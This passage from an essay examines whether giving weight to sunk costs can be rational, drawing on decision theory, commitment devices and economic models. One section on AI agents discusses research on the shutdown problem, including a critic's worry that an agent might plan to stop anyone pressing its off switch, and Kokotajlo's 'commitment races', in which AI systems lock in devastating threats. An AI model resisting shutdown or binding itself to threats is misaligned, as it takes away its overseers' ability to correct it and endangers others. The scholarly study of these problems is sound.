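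The policies differ when the ticket was free. If you accepted it instead of a night at home, following precedent still means going, but Thornley's rule allows you to stay home, because a night at home is no worse than it was when you turned it down. A purely conservative person sticks to the current plan whether or not they paid for it. So only Thornley's rule makes the payment itself matter, while the other policies explain why people stick with what they have chosen or already have. None of them makes the tendency to continue grow steadily with the amount spent, as the sunk-cost weight λ does.

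Sher and colleagues report an experiment that included no sunk costs. They showed 470 business school undergraduates a picture of a university mug. Some imagined owning it and named the lowest price at which they would sell, which averaged $11.23. Others named the highest price at which they would buy, which averaged $7.02. The usual explanation for this gap is loss aversion, meaning that owners feel that selling the mug would be a loss. Two other groups imagined choosing between the mug and some money. Those who named the smallest sum they would take instead of the mug averaged $9.50, and those who named the largest sum they would give up for it averaged $7.36. A gap of $2.14 remained even though these students had not imagined owning the mug.

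Sher and colleagues think that people have no clear preference within a range of prices and are reluctant to commit themselves inside it, which fits the numbers well. Ownership may still have some effect of its own, since the gap between sellers and buyers was about twice as large, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, argues that this kind of explanation is attractive because a person's preferences stay the same whatever they own. If preferences changed with every purchase, no one could say whether a purchase had made anyone better off.

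Some independent evidence suggests that people's preferences have gaps. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran experiments with real goods in which some participants had to choose and others could pay a small cost to put off choosing. Those who could defer generally chose more consistently, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behavior better than the standard model did. Someone who pays to put off a choice may well have no preference yet, but this doesn't show whether they would stick to a choice once they made it.

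Sher and colleagues also used computer simulations to compare the policies. Each trader held two goods, and each good had two qualities. A trader preferred one good to another only if it was better in both respects. Pairs of traders with different policies received the same 50 random offers, and the researchers counted how often one ended up with a clearly better bundle. Over a million runs, traders who followed their own precedents often beat traders who settled open choices at random, and never lost to them. Against traders who kept what they had unless offered a clear improvement, they came out ahead in only 0.34% of cases and never behind.

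This changed when the traders could forget, because following precedent helps only if you accurately remember what you chose and what you turned down. With a 1% chance of forgetting each precedent in each round, the traders who followed precedent sometimes did worse than those who kept what they had, and at 10% they did so much more often.

### Which textbook cases this covers

The argument works best for choices between things that differ in kind, where neither is a clear favorite. A student who can't rank law against medicine might start law, switch to medicine after a year, then switch back and qualify as a lawyer two years late. She would have done better to stay in law. If she had stayed in medicine after the first switch, she would at least have avoided an outcome clearly worse than one she had given up.

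The theory of unranked options does not justify continuing when people clearly prefer to stop. The couple on the road to the resort expect a better weekend at home, so they should turn back. The firm that would lose another 10 by finishing its project can rank 0 above −10, so the theory does not justify its λ of 0.25. The same goes for anyone who is sure they would rather spend Saturday at home.

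Many textbook cases also involve a surprise, which Thornley's proof excludes by assuming that the agent knows what is coming. Suppose it snows on the night of the opera. Staying home without the $100 is still worse than staying home with it, the option you turned down, but now going may be worse than that option too. If so, the rule forbids both going and staying home. It favors going only if an opera in the snow is no worse than the option you turned down. Having bought the ticket therefore gives you a reason to go only if you could reasonably have bought it knowing that it would snow.

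The argument is therefore much narrower than some popular accounts of it. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), an article about the research by Sher and colleagues, cites Tu Youyou, who searched about 2,000 traditional Chinese recipes before finding a treatment for malaria. It also cites John le Carré, whose first two novels sold modestly before the third became a bestseller. But a good chance of success is a forward-looking reason to continue, and we know about these two people because they succeeded. The article concedes that the Concorde called for a change of direction.

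### Risks already borne

History can also matter to people whose preferences are complete. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) defends agents who violate expected utility theory, which values a gamble by weighting each outcome by its probability. In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin objects that his mother still prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, so she should toss again.

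If the choice began now, Benjamin would be right to ask for another toss, and by the same reasoning his mother would have to keep tossing the coin forever. Machina thinks she can reply that Benjamin has had his chance. Although the risk is over, he bore it, and that affects what she should do now.

The same problem arises with money. Suppose a lottery has an 89% chance of giving you nothing, and otherwise lets you choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Many people would plan to gamble, because at the outset they are comparing an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million. But if they were offered only the final choice, with no lottery before it, many of the same people would take the certain million. Such a person will abandon their plan if they treat the final choice as a fresh start, and might have paid beforehand to prevent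 this. An agent of Machina's kind takes into account the 89% risk it has already run, and carries out the plan.

Defenders of separability can explain the mother's behavior without giving up their principle. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", and the mother can prefer the fair outcome while looking only forward. This is the redescription move again, and it seems reasonable here because Benjamin had a claim to a fair chance. In the lottery, however, nobody has such a claim. If you now prefer the certain million, it is hard to see why an 89% risk that has already passed should make you gamble.

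Machina's side can answer that an agent who drops the plan does badly by its own standards. Defenders of separability usually make that charge against agents like Machina's, but *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that it fails. Either such agents care about the spread of chances for its own sake, in which case their behavior over time hasn't been shown to be irrational, or they care about gambles only for what they may lead to, in which case they can avoid the damaging sequences of choices without making their preferences separable. If this is right, an agent may take into account the risks it has run, but it doesn't follow that every agent should.

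Machina's argument gives no general support for persistence, either, since it implies that the mother should stop tossing the coin. Similarly, if a firm plans to quit a project once it has spent 50 and found nothing, counting the risk it has borne gives it a reason to quit on schedule.

### AI agents with unranked options

Some AI researchers have argued that advanced agents will have complete preferences, because agents with gaps in their preferences would fall into traps like the swap from A to A-minus. Thornley rejects this argument and wants to build gaps into AI agents, because an agent with no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time would have less reason to resist being switched off. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives such agents a rule much like Thornley's. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that wasn't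 clearly worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that this protects agents from foreseeable losses, even under uncertainty. In the comments on the paper, a critic objects that the agent will in effect pick a plan at the start and then act as though its preferences were complete. That plan might include stopping anyone from pressing the off switch. Petersen replies that the agent's preferences still have gaps, because an agent that picks B over A-plus today might pick A-plus when offered the same choice again. But Petersen agrees that the rule can't make an agent accept shutdown without the other parts of Thornley's proposal.

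Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the gaps themselves make an agent less useful. He discusses agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins in a small grid without tending to make the game longer or shorter. In one of his examples, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both coins. The specially trained agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins. This is a serious drawback, but it comes from having no preference about the length of the game. An agent that remembers what it has turned down, and has gaps only between things like eggs and albums, would still press the button every time.

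## How commitment devices work and which need an agent that honors the past

Someone who can rank every option may still want to bind themselves, because their ranking may change before they have to choose. Temptation is the most familiar cause. Nozick (2024) explains it with a theory from the psychologist George Ainslie in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, a 1991 lecture that he reworked for a 1993 book. In Ainslie's theory, people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and its value can rise so steeply near the end of the wait that they come to prefer a small reward soon to a larger one later.

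Suppose someone divides the value of each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Today, a reward of 6 in ten days is worth 0.55 and a reward of 10 in thirteen days is worth 0.71, so they plan to wait for the larger one. On the tenth day, the smaller reward is worth 6 and the larger one only 2.5, so they take the smaller.

Nozick argues that the plan should count for more than the later preference because the later preference is unrepresentative. The person prefers the larger reward before the temptation starts and, after giving in, wishes they had waited, so they favor waiting most of the time. He offers this as a rule of thumb and leaves open how to treat a temptation that lasts longer than the calm periods around it.

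### Ropes, deposits and tickets

Some commitment devices remove the tempting option. Ulysses wanted to sail safely past the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Nozick mentions a government that wants to borrow and promises not to inflate the debt away. Once people have lent the money, inflation becomes the government's best policy, and lenders can foresee this. One remedy is to put the currency under an agency that follows fixed rules and is independent of the legislature.

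Other devices leave the option open but make it cost more. You might bet a friend that you will finish an essay by Friday, or hand over a deposit that the friend keeps if you fail. Until Friday, you can still get the deposit back by finishing, so it isn't sunk yet. The $100 that Bass's couple paid the resort is sunk, because the resort keeps it whatever they do.

A device can also rely on the agent's regard for what has already happened. A prepaid ticket works this way when the buyer goes to the event to avoid wasting the money. So does your promise to pay someone after they have done a job, if no court will enforce it and nobody else will hear of it. Once the work is finished, you will pay only if you give weight to the promise or to the work.

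We can tell these devices apart by using the two-choosers comparison again. Suppose a newcomer makes the later choice, and differs only in having no history. Ulysses's ropes would still stop the newcomer from steering towards the Sirens, and a newcomer who stood to lose a deposit would have the same reason to finish the essay. But a newcomer holding a ticket they never paid for would do whatever they felt like that evening, and one who had promised nothing would keep the money. A forward-looking agent chooses as the newcomer would, so it can bind itself with ropes and deposits but not with prepaid tickets or unenforceable promises.

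Many real devices combine these mechanisms. Walton's *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste* describes Mary, who pays $2,000 for a treadmill because she expects owning it to make her exercise. Having it at home saves her a drive to the gym, which would help a forward-looking owner too, but she may also be counting on her reluctance to waste $2,000. Walton also cites the social theorist Jon Elster's example of an electronics firm that buys equipment to deter competitors. If the equipment lets the firm produce cheaply, the firm has good reason to stay in the market even if a rival enters, and the rival knows this. If the equipment is useless, only a firm that honors sunk costs would stay because of it.

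Elster's list of devices also includes rewards, delays, and ways of changing what one will want, know or feel. All of these can work on a forward-looking agent because they change the situation it will face or its state of mind when it chooses.

### What a prepaid ticket can do

Nozick uses prepaid tickets to get himself out to plays and concerts on nights when he feels lazy. He gives no numbers, but suppose a ticket costs 30 and the buyer's sunk-cost weight λ is 0.2. On the night, she attaches a penalty of 6 to staying home. If laziness would otherwise make staying home look better by 4, she goes, as she intended when she bought the ticket.

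Now suppose a storm would make going out 5 worse for her than staying in, even by the standards she had when she bought the ticket. The penalty is still 6, so she goes, and this time it is a mistake. Walton describes a similar case, in which a family has paid $40 for tickets to a basketball game 60 miles away. They drive there through a snowstorm, though they admit they would have stayed home if the tickets had been a gift.

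A cheaper ticket could solve the buyer's problem. At a price of 24, the penalty is 4.8, which is enough to overcome the laziness but not the storm. But if the laziness were worth 5 and the storm only 4, no price would get her out on lazy nights and keep her in on stormy ones, because the penalty depends on how much she paid and not on why she wants to stay in. It would be better to give a friend a deposit of 6, to be returned if she goes or if there is a storm. That would also work for someone with a λ of zero.

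Nozick accepts that honoring sunk costs sometimes does harm. He imagines a pill that would cure people of it for good, and thinks that whether to take it depends on how often each kind of case comes up and how much is at stake. Suppose that, on reflection, going out on a lazy night is worth 10 to the ticket holder, while going out in a storm costs her 5. She should then refuse the pill as long as stormy nights are less than twice as common as lazy ones. (Economists have formal models of this kind of self-management.)

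Walton reports Steele's 1996 criticism that the example need not involve sunk costs, because someone who buys a ticket early doesn't have to pay on the night, and this changes the later choice. If a ticket at the door also costs 30, then on a lazy night, going is worth 34 less than staying home to someone without a ticket. Buying early reduces that gap to 4 for any agent, including a forward-looking one.

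Steele's point therefore explains most of the gap, because people with tickets don't have to pay at the door and people without them do. It doesn't explain the last 4, because it gives no reason why buyers would go more often than people who got their tickets free. Those people don't have to pay at the door either, and they stay home on a lazy night.

Doody mentions another of Steele's objections, that Nozick shows only that it is useful to be a person who honors sunk costs, which doesn't make the 30 a reason to go out tonight. Susan Hurley, whom Nozick credits in a footnote, raised a related worry about whether people can expect to honor a cost if their only reason for incurring it was to make themselves honor it later. A person with a fixed λ would honor it regardless, but a more reflective person might remember on the night that the payment was only a trick, and stay home.

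The defense also covers only some purchases. Doody contrasts two people who buy the same opera ticket. One finds opera tedious but longs to appreciate it, and wants to make her future self go whether or not she feels like it. The other just wants the option of going. A pull to use the ticket helps the first buyer but works against the second. Suppose the second buyer is equally likely to be in the mood or not. The evening is worth 70 to her if she is, but going would leave her 5 worse off than staying in if she isn't. If she looks only forward on the night, she goes only when she is in the mood, and her expected gain is 5 after paying 30 for the ticket. With a λ of 0.2, she goes either way, and her expected gain falls to 2.5.

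Doody thinks that many classic examples involve buying an option. France and Britain presumably wanted the Concorde only if it would make money, and were not trying to force their future governments to build it at a loss. If so, Nozick's argument does not justify their decision to continue.

Nozick extends his argument to personal rules such as "never eat snacks between meals". Adopting the rule makes one snack stand for all the others, so breaking it today seems to bring all the harm of snacking for years. The more effort a person has put into keeping the rule, the more they lose by breaking it, because if they can't keep this rule after so much effort, they can hardly expect to keep another. Nozick insists that only someone who honors sunk costs can reason like this. That seems too strong, because a forward-looking dieter can treat 200 days without snacks as evidence that this rule works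 for them and that an untested one may not.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Some commitments matter because of how another person will respond to them. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses a case from Derek Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver has no way to make her pay, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1 million.

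Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause, leads to disaster here:

1. Once she is in the city, paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.
2. So she would keep the money.
3. If she knows this about herself while she is still in the desert, she can't honestly say that she will pay.
4. The driver will almost certainly detect the lie and leave her there.

If the driver's errors are equally common in both directions, a woman who would pay can expect to be $989,010 better off than if she were left in the desert, compared with $10,000 for a woman who wouldn't. Being someone who pays is better as long as the driver is right slightly more than half the time. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good the news of it would be, doesn't support paying, because once she is in the city, it would be bad news to learn that she was $1,000 poorer.

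An enforceable contract would save her, but there isn't one. Edward McClennen's solution is resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out a plan because she adopted it, even when deviating now looks better. The woman resolves in the desert to pay, can say so honestly, and pays when she arrives. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a similar view, but required that carrying out the plan leave the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. Paying meets this requirement, because without the plan she would probably be dead. Carrying out a failed threat doesn't meet it. If a shopkeeper threatens a rival with a ruinously expensive lawsuit and the rival opens a shop anyway, suing would leave the shopkeeper worse off than if he had never made the threat.

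A resolute agent needn't honor sunk costs. In the comments on Weatherson's post, one participant said that many philosophers recommend choosing a course of action and sticking to it in some circumstances, but few recommend using past costs as a reason at later stages. A resolute ticket holder could plan to go to the opera unless there is a storm. She would then go even if she felt lazy and stay home if there was a storm, however much she had paid.

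Functional decision theory also leads the woman to pay, but for a different reason. Two calculators that add the same numbers will show the same answer even if neither affects the other. Similarly, if the driver works out how she will decide, the driver's judgment in the desert and her decision in the city both depend on what her way of making decisions produces. She therefore pays, because if it produced "pay" she would get a ride for $1,000, and if it produced "keep the money" the driver would leave her in the desert.

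In the closely related updateless decision theory, an agent follows whatever policy looked best before it learned what situation it was in. Before the driver decides whether to offer a ride, the best policy is to pay on reaching the city, so the agent still pays after the ride.

The main argument for these theories is that their followers get more of what they want. If the woman would gladly have signed a binding contract in the desert, it seems sensible for her to act as though she had, which saves her the trouble of arranging one. A causal decision theorist can reply that a contract would have changed her situation in the city by giving her something to lose, whereas without one she is just giving away $1,000. Being disposed to pay was useful, but that doesn't show that paying is rational once the ride is over.

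This is Steele's objection to Nozick again. It has some force against advice to someone who is already in the city, but less against advice to a person who can still shape her dispositions or to someone designing an agent. Functional decision theory also has a technical problem. Its followers have to ask what would be true if a fixed calculation had a different result, which is like asking what would be true if 6,288 plus 1,048 were not 7,336. *Functional Decision Theory* concedes that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and treats this as the theory's main drawback.

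### Kavka's toxin puzzle

In a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable machine will read your intention at midnight, and if you do intend to drink, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep it. The rules forbid bets, hypnosis and other ways of forcing yourself to drink.

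By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking can only make you ill. If you follow causal decision theory, you won't drink. Since you know this tonight, you can't sincerely intend to drink, so you get nothing. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them. They also need a reason to do what they intend.

A resolute agent can form the plan, collect the money and drink. The plan passes Gauthier's test, because a day's illness with $1 million is better than neither. A functional agent also drinks if the machine's reading depends on how she will decide tomorrow. If the machine responded only to a feeling of determination tonight, which she could have whether or not she drank the next day, she would have no reason to drink.

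| | Lazy night (4) | Stormy night (5) | Hitchhiker in the city | Toxin, after the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal agent, λ = 0 | Stays home | Stays home | Keeps the $1,000 | Doesn't drink |
| Causal agent, λ = 0.2 | Goes | Goes | Keeps the $1,000 | Doesn't drink |
| Resolute agent who planned for storms | Goes | Stays home | Pays | Drinks |
| Functional or updateless agent | Goes, if it judges by its earlier tastes | Stays home | Pays | Drinks |

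A sunk-cost weight makes no difference in either puzzle. When the hitchhiker reaches the city, the driver has spent time and fuel but she has spent nothing, so any share of her spending is zero. A λ of 0.9 would make her sit through a terrible opera because she had paid for the ticket, but it would not make her pay the driver.

### Is a promise a sunk cost?

*Functional Decision Theory* compares the hitchhiker with a case in which nobody has made a promise. You see two transparent boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other $1 million, and you may take one or both. A predictor put in the $1 million only because she foresaw that you would leave the $1,000. The problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, with the predictor in place of the driver, but the usual view is that you should take both boxes. The paper suggests that people may judge the cases differently because the money in the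 box is so vivid, or because the hitchhiker would be betraying someone who saved her life.

The moral explanation seems better. The driver has a claim to $1,000, and nobody has a claim to the money in the box. Someone could pay the driver for that reason without accepting functional decision theory. They would also pay a driver who picked up every stranded traveler without trying to judge who was honest. An agent who follows functional decision theory might not pay that driver, because her decision would have made no difference to whether she got the ride.

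Bass argued that keeping a promise is like honoring a sunk cost because both give weight to something in the past. The promise is in the past, but the creditor's claim is present. A promise also works differently from a sunk cost. Suppose the firm that has spent 60 on its project had promised the result to a customer, and the customer says they no longer want it. If the firm was continuing only to keep its promise, it can now stop, because the customer has released it. If the firm instead honors sunk costs with a λ of 0.25, it still faces a penalty of 15 for stopping, so it continues and loses another 10.

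The strength of a claim also doesn't depend on how much the person who made the promise has spent. A promise can bind someone who has spent nothing, like the hitchhiker. A builder can also promise the neighbors to abandon a half-finished extension, and giving weight to sunk costs would make the builder more reluctant to keep that promise.

Bass could correctly reply that the claim itself depends on the past, so a strict forward-looking rule excludes it along with sunk costs. But the reason for ignoring sunk costs doesn't apply to the claim. The price of an opera ticket is gone whether or not the buyer attends, whereas the passenger's choice still determines whether the driver gets the $1,000 owed.

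Deathbed promises are harder to explain this way, because the person with the claim is dead. Anyone who thinks such promises bind must hold either that the dead can have claims or that something else about the past gives a reason to keep them, such as Kelly's respect for other people's projects. For promises between the living, an agent that gives sunk costs no weight (λ = 0) can still keep its word. Removing an AI agent's weight on sunk costs therefore needn't make it less trustworthy, but whether language models keep their promises has to be tested by experiment.

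### Changing oneself in advance

An agent that can change its own dispositions can also bind itself that way. Suppose a causal agent thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that it will someday need a lift from Parfit's driver. Being disposed to pay would be worth about $98 to it now, because the change would cause the driver to trust it later. So by its own standards, it should make the change if doing so costs less than $98. *Functional Decision Theory* criticizes causal decision theory because its followers would choose to stop following it in future cases like this. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this result and hold that being inconsistent over time can be rational.

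Such a change would also help with a problem of trust that Nozick noticed. If someone told him they held a principle only because it reassured other people, he would wonder whether they would abandon it for enough money. He would rather deal with someone who thought the principle was right. But if he could inspect a program's code and see that it would pay, he wouldn't have to guess at its motives.

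A causal agent has to commit to refusing blackmail before the blackmailer reads its code. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), describe a blackmailer who has already read an agent's original code and uses it to predict whether the agent will pay. Changing itself now can't affect the code the blackmailer has read, so a causal agent sees no benefit in the change, and neither it nor anything it would turn itself into will refuse to pay. Soares and Fallenstein would prefer an agent that recognizes that if it decides to make the change, anyone studying its original code would foresee that decision and not bother to blackmail it.

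### Commitment races

If commitments work only on those who learn of them in time, agents have a reason to commit quickly. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that judge their options only by expected consequences and ignore whether someone's bad behavior left them with those options. He calls them cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation, and bullies because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate.

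Two such agents might play Chicken, in which drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Honoring sunk costs could have a similar effect. Nozick suggests that people known to stick to their projects however much they lose by it would receive fewer threats, and that this could benefit even someone who was never tempted and dealt only with perfectly rational people. But if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

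Kokotajlo worries that advanced AI systems could do something similar while trying to protect themselves from bullying. In his example, two systems resolve early on to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

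Suppose the two systems have 100 units to divide, and the system that follows Nash can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for the system that can use all 100 and 33 for the other. So the first system insists on 67 and the system that follows Nash insists on 50, for a total of 117 when only 100 are available. Each regards the other's demand as bullying and has committed itself to fight.

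One objection is that systems clever enough to do this would foresee the danger. Kokotajlo answers that they would benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may commit before they have thought carefully enough. Committing sooner here means knowing less about the other side's commitments when making one's own, not necessarily acting earlier in time, because an agent that knows about those commitments will adapt to them.

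People seldom carry out devastating threats, but Kokotajlo doubts that this is good evidence that AI systems would seldom do so. Unlike a person, a program could bind itself for life at will by changing its code, and others might find its commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against than any person, or care less about their reputation. He doesn't think disastrous commitments are the most likely outcome and isn't certain the problem is big, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

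An obvious remedy is to make commitments with exceptions, such as a promise to reconsider if the other side has a different but reasonable idea of fairness. But Nozick's discussion of principles suggests that the more closely a principle fits the details of each case, the harder it is for others to check that someone is following it, and the less it reassures them. A system that could reconsider for any good reason would avoid some wars, but it might also invite threats from opponents who hoped to change its mind.

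Regard for the past could help or hurt in these conflicts. An agent that refused to reward threats because of how they arose would be harder to bully than Kokotajlo's cowards. But an agent that gave weight to sunk costs would find a fight harder to end, because the penalty for giving up would grow with every round.

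## Economic models in which weight on sunk costs helps or hurts

An agent that hates to give up will win some contests and waste money in others. Economists have built models of when giving weight to sunk costs helps an agent. Most of the models in which it helps assume that the agent lacks something, such as a good memory, self-control or an enforceable contract.

### Forgetting why a project began

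Suppose a developer starts an apartment building after studying local rents, maintenance costs and other investments. A year later, the project is over budget. She has receipts for everything she has spent, but she can't remember how profitable she expected the building to be. Baliga and Ely (2011) argue in *Mnemonomics* that the amount she has spent should influence whether she continues.

In Baliga and Ely's model, a project needs two payments, one to start it and one to finish it. The investor learns the project's expected value, X, and the starting cost, then decides whether to begin. Later she learns the finishing cost, which is unrelated to X or the starting cost. If she remembers X, she should finish whenever that costs less than X, regardless of what she paid to start. If she has forgotten X, she can estimate it from the starting cost. She would have paid a large sum only if X was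 high, so the more she paid, the higher the finishing cost she should accept. They call this the Concorde effect. Even a vague memory of the starting cost helps her, as long as her memory of X is imperfect.

A high starting cost can also be a reason to expect less from a project. For example, an oil company whose wells were unusually expensive to drill may also face high extraction costs. Baliga and Ely use the term "pro-rata effect" for the resulting tendency to quit. This effect can be present at the same time as the Concorde effect. In an example they work out, the pro-rata effect is stronger for projects that are cheap to start, and the Concorde effect is stronger for expensive ones.

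The investor with the poor memory may be an organization whose managers come and go. When Lou Gerstner took over IBM from John Akers in 1993, he kept Akers's restructuring plan. Baliga and Ely suggest that the plan preserved information that had left with Akers. Gerstner's explanation was simpler. He said he wanted to see the current system in place before trying alternatives.

Baliga and Ely tested the theory on 100 MBA students. Each project was worth 7 or 12, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to finish, with equal chances in each case. The students saw two numbers, one marked as the project's true value. They decided which projects to start before deciding whether to finish any of them, and the mark was gone by the time they made the second set of decisions. Few could have recalled which number was right when the two were 7 and 12, but they had nothing to remember when both were 12.

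The starting cost could help students infer what the project was worth. Paying 6 to start a project worth 7 makes no sense, because it can at best break even. A student who had paid 6 could therefore infer that the project was worth 12, so it was worth paying 10 to finish it. A student who had paid 1 could not tell which value the project had, and its average value of 9.5 was too low to justify paying 10.

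| Share of projects finished when finishing cost 10 | Paid 1 to start | Paid 6 to start |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers were 12 | 90% | 58% |
| The numbers were 7 and 12 | 34% | 43% |

When the students knew that a project was worth 12, they should always have finished it, but those who had paid more were much less likely to. When they had to rely on memory, those who had paid more were 9 percentage points more likely to finish, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Baliga and Ely rely mainly on the 41-point change in this difference between the two conditions, which is highly significant. They also looked separately at students who had always finished the projects they knew to be worth 12. When these students had to rely on memory, they finished 50% of the projects that had cost 6 and 32% of those that had cost 1 (p = 0.059).

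Forgetting therefore seems to have shifted the students' choices in the direction the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts no bias when the value is visible, and the students showed a large bias in that case. Baliga and Ely suggest that they were following a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where high early costs often mean more costs to come. The students also made little use of the initial cost as a clue. Anyone who reasoned as the model assumes would have finished every project that had cost 6 to start, but the students abandoned 57% of them.

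People start expensive projects only when they expect a lot from them. The model therefore implies that if a researcher working outside the laboratory can't measure those expectations exactly, even investors with perfect memories and no bias will appear to finish projects because they were expensive.

### Odds, reputations and budgets

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that reacting to sunk costs is often rational, because of the information they carry, the agent's reputation, or limits on money and time.

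Their argument about information, as Baliga and Ely summarize it, applies to projects where having invested a lot without finishing suggests that little remains to be done. Suppose a key worth 5 is in one of ten boxes, and each box costs 1 to open. Finding it takes 5.5 boxes on average, so the search isn't worth starting. But if someone has already opened two empty boxes, the average number left to open is 4.5, so the search is worth continuing. This works only because each failure makes success at the next attempt more likely, which isn't true of a slot machine.

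Concern for reputation can lead a manager to finish a losing project when outsiders can't see why she would quit. Suppose that finishing would lose her firm 10 and reduce her bonus by a tenth of that, or 1. If quitting would make other employers think she had chosen badly, and so reduce her future pay by 3, she will finish, because that leaves her 2 better off than quitting. If everyone could see that the project's costs had risen for reasons nobody could have foreseen, quitting wouldn't hurt her reputation and she would stop.

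Past spending can also matter because it reduces the money a firm has left. Suppose a firm started with 100, has spent 60 on a project and can't borrow. Finishing the project would cost 30 and bring in 35. A better project would cost 50 and bring in 70. With its original 100 the firm would choose the better project, but it has only 40 left, so it should finish the one it has.

None of these agents gives weight to sunk costs. A newcomer who took over the search after two empty boxes should also open the third, and a firm that had only ever had 40 should finish the half-built project if somebody gave it one. These arguments explain why sensible people's choices may correlate with their past spending, but they don't justify a sunk-cost weight above zero.

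### Persuading a later self

Nozick's ticket buyer already dislikes wasting money and uses that dislike. Hong and Zhao (2015), in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Disciplining Device*, try to explain why a past payment should influence a later self. One of their examples is a gangster who thinks of leaving the gang and hesitates when he sees his tattoos.

In one model, someone begins a project and learns how likely it is to succeed. They can then take a costly action, such as getting a tattoo, that does nothing for the project. Later, they have forgotten the odds but can still see what they did, and they must decide whether to bear the cost of continuing. The person also has present bias, so they give too much weight to whatever is immediate.

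Suppose success is worth 100 and arrives some time after the person pays to continue. A strong project has an 80% chance of success and a weak one 40%. At the start, it makes sense to plan to pay up to 80 to continue a strong project and up to 40 to continue a weak one. But when payment is due, the person counts the delayed reward at half its value. They will pay no more than 40 for the strong project and 20 for the weak one, so they quit too often.

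The earlier self wants to make the later self more optimistic. Leaving a note that says "this is a strong project" won't help, because an earlier self with a weak project would want to leave the same note. If the later self believed it, they would pay up to 40 to continue the weak project, as the earlier self wishes. The later self therefore has no reason to trust the note.

An expensive action can be more convincing. Suppose the cost of continuing is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. To the earlier self, who also counts later gains at half, convincing the later self that the project is strong is worth 1 if the project is weak and 5 if it is strong. An action that would cost someone with a weak project slightly more than 1 is therefore worthwhile only for someone with a strong one. Hong and Zhao assume that the action also costs less for people with better prospects. A later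 self who sees the tattoo can then conclude that the project was strong. When there are many grades of project, the chance of continuing rises steadily with the amount spent.

This result needs both forgetting and present bias. Without present bias, the two selves would want the same thing, so the later self could trust the note and the tattoo would be unnecessary. In Baliga and Ely's model, past spending matters even without present bias, because the investor has to pay the initial cost to start the project rather than choosing it as a message.

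Hong and Zhao's account also fits Doody's case of the clerk who hands over an opera ticket by mistake, because an accidental loss gives the later self no evidence of what the earlier self knew. But the model makes a strong assumption about memory, that the person forgets the odds while remembering the action and what it meant. This is more plausible for a tattoo from ten years ago than for a ticket bought last week.

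Hong and Zhao later developed the model with Huang in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device*. They found that when present bias is mild, past spending can instead help a person's earlier and later selves coordinate, and a laboratory experiment gave results consistent with their theory. In a separate experiment, *Sunk Cost Bias and Time Inconsistency* found that sunk costs can leave people better off by increasing their effort.

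### A bias that natural selection might favor

Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Honoring Sunk Costs*, offer another explanation of why past investment influences people's choices. They imagine someone in the distant past who has cleared a field and sown a crop. Before the harvest, a tempting opportunity arises that would require abandoning the field. Because the temptation is immediate, the person gives the harvest too little weight. In the model, natural selection can't remove this impulse, but it can change how hard the remaining work feels.

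Suppose the remaining work costs 4 and the harvest is worth 10, so going on is worth 6. A tempted person counts this at three quarters of its value, or 4.5, and leaves for a temptation worth 5, ending up 1 worse off. If the work seemed to cost only 3, going on would seem worth 5.25 and they would stay. But if it seemed to cost only 1, going on would seem worth 6.75, and they would wrongly turn down a temptation worth 6.5. Eswaran and Neary prove that a person does best when the remaining work feels less costly than it is. To an onlooker, such a person seems to be honoring a sunk cost.

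Unlike the penalty set by λ, this bias doesn't always get stronger as people invest more. In an example that Eswaran and Neary plot, the felt cost of the remaining work falls and then rises as the initial investment grows. Their argument also shows only that such a bias would have been useful, which doesn't establish that people evolved it.

They describe a second benefit, in contests over property. Someone who underestimates the cost of defending a crop will fight harder for it, which discourages thieves and makes planting more worthwhile. Natural selection would favor producers who underestimate the cost of fighting and would-be thieves who overestimate it.

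### Getting an investment back

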